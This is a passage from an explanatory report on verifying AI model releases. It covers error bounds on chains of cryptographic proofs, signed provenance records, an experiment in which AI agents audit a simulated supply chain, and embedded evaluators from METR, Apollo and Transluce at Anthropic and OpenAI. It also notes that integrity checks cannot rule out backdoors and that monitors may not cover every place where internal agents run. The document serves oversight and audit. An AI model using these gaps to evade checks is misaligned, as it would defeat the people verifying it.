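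Each proof also has to specify its place in the chain. Rizzini and colleagues require every piece of evidence to include the training round and the commitments it refers to, so that a verifier can detect evidence copied from another round. For a released model, each conversion proof should identify the release version and the commitments to the files before and after the change.

### Adding up the chances of error

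A chain of claims is false if any of its links is false. Suppose the release relies on six proofs, each with an error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. A company that had to decide in advance which link to falsify would have only that one chance. But it may be able to try a false proof in private and submit an honest one if the attempt fails. It then has a chance at every link, and the total is at most

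6 × 2⁻⁴⁰,

or about one in 183 billion. Adding the errors gives a safe upper limit even if they are not independent.

The replies add more to the total chance of error than the links do because there are far more replies. If the service proves a million replies, each with the same error probability, the chance that at least one false reply passes verification is at most about one in 1.1 million.

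The whole chain is only about as reliable as its weakest proof. If an auditor replays enough of the training run to have a 90% chance of finding a false step, the limit on the chain's chance of missing a false claim is just over 10%, however strong the other five proofs are. If a run the size of OPEN-1B's contains one false step and auditors check 230 steps, they will miss it 99.7% of the time, so a chain that relies on that audit gives almost no protection against a single false step.

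Tolerances do not belong in this sum, because they change what is being claimed. FlashProve-Next's default claim can be true when 49% of the computation is wrong, and a smaller chance of error does not make that claim stricter. It does not narrow the margin of ±1.9 points on the test score either. Assumptions such as the honesty of a chip maker also do not belong in the sum, because no one can put a reliable number on them. If the chain relies on three such assumptions, all three have to hold.

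Honest providers face a similar problem with false alarms. If a client applies five statistical checks and each wrongly rejects 1% of honest replies, up to 5% of honest replies will fail at least one check.

### Signed records and unchecked claims

Most companies that pass model files along a pipeline would find signatures far easier to adopt than proofs. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signed records for the whole path from training to deployment. A training record lists the data, code, software versions, settings, hardware and logs of a run. A release record includes the file format, any code inside the file and the results of security scans. The signer attaches each record to the hash of the file, so nobody can move the record to another file unnoticed.

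Before a file enters a company's systems, a "promotion gate" checks its signatures, scans it, and then admits, blocks or quarantines it. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. The paper is a position paper that sets out how to test the gate but has no results yet.

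In the invented release, the company could sign the statement "this file is the 8-bit copy of that one". A stranger could not forge it, and the company would have trouble denying it later. But the company could sign the same statement about a file of zeros, because the signature does not depend on the conversion. The paper calls such claims "verifiable", meaning that a reader can confirm who made a claim and which file it is about. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos warn that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor.

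A signature from someone who repeated the conversion would be better evidence, but the reader would still need to know whether the signer repeated it or relied on an earlier signature. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested a related problem with language models. Six AI agents handled successive steps of a simulated supply chain and filed reports. An auditor model then had to work out where a fault had entered.

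With one set of agents, no report named the true step in 59.5% of cases. In those cases, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the original documents. Guessing among the five possible steps would have been right 20% of the time. When Arslan deleted only the agents' suspicions and kept their observations, the auditor's success rose to about 45%. In cases where an agent had named the true step, the same deletion lowered the auditor's success from 70.5% to 55.7%.

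The experiment tested language models looking for faults in simulated shipments, so its numbers do not apply to people who audit model releases. It does support the precaution of giving an auditor the files and the conversion program, not just a statement that someone has checked them.

### Questions to ask about any proof

A client or regulator who is offered a proof can ask:

1. Which file is it about? Compare its commitment with the one for the service in use. A matching model name is not enough.
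2. What relation does it prove? Look for what is missing, such as the dataset, the hidden prompt or the stopping rule.
3. Who chose the challenge, and when? The prover should have fixed its material first and should have had no way to draw again.
4. What tolerance does it allow? Work out whether the prover could skip the work, or use a cheaper model, and stay within it.
5. How likely is it to miss the smallest change that matters? For a backdoor this may be one training step, and for a medical answer one word.
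6. Whose word does it still rely on? This could be a chip maker, a signer, an auditor, or the registry that published the commitment.

The first question is enough to expose the problem with the company's 90% score. Exposing the problem with a signed record of the 8-bit conversion takes the second question, because the record does not prove any relation between the two files.

### Evaluators inside the companies

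In late 2026, outside scrutiny of the leading developers relies mainly on access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

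*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of six METR researchers' access to Anthropic. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

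According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, without payment from Anthropic. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Readers can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, a much broader right than the one it announced in October, which covered only narrow categories.

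OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a few models and to selected internal evaluations. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

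Transluce adds that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for a four-month pilot (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under one condition of the pilot, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Like a signed provenance record, such an attestation shows who made the statement but not that it is true.

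Commitments would already help with these assessments. An assessor could publish a commitment to each checkpoint it tested, mixing in random bits so that the commitment revealed nothing about the checkpoint. If OpenAI later released a model, it could open the commitment or prove that the released file came from that checkpoint. Readers would then know whether the assessment covered the model they were using.

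Commitments could also limit the company's control over what assessors see. Before Transluce reviewed any transcripts, OpenAI could commit to the complete set and let Transluce draw a random sample. This would prevent OpenAI from choosing the sample, but it would not reveal transcripts that OpenAI had left out of the set.

Proofs could make redacted evidence more useful to the public. Anthropic could commit to the secret benchmark scores behind METR's estimate and prove that applying METR's formula to them gives the published rate. The public could then check the arithmetic without seeing the scores. It would still depend on METR to judge whether the scores were genuine and the formula was sensible.

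Anthropic also suggests using proofs of inference for internal security and to help verify that companies keep to limits on the pace of AI development.

Assessors need access to answer many of their questions, because a proof needs a relation that someone has written down in advance, and these questions have none. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used private data to check Anthropic's conclusions. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement was about how to interpret the evidence, so a proof of computation could not have settled it.

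Other questions are about the company more than any file. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. An assessor would need to know whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, and how staff respond to a warning. A proof could show that a monitor had checked every entry in a committed log, but someone inside the company would have to find out whether the log was complete.

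*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that such assessments start with the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. To repeat a test, a later team needs the same weights, prompt and settings. If the first team publishes commitments to all three, the later team can check that it is using the same ones.
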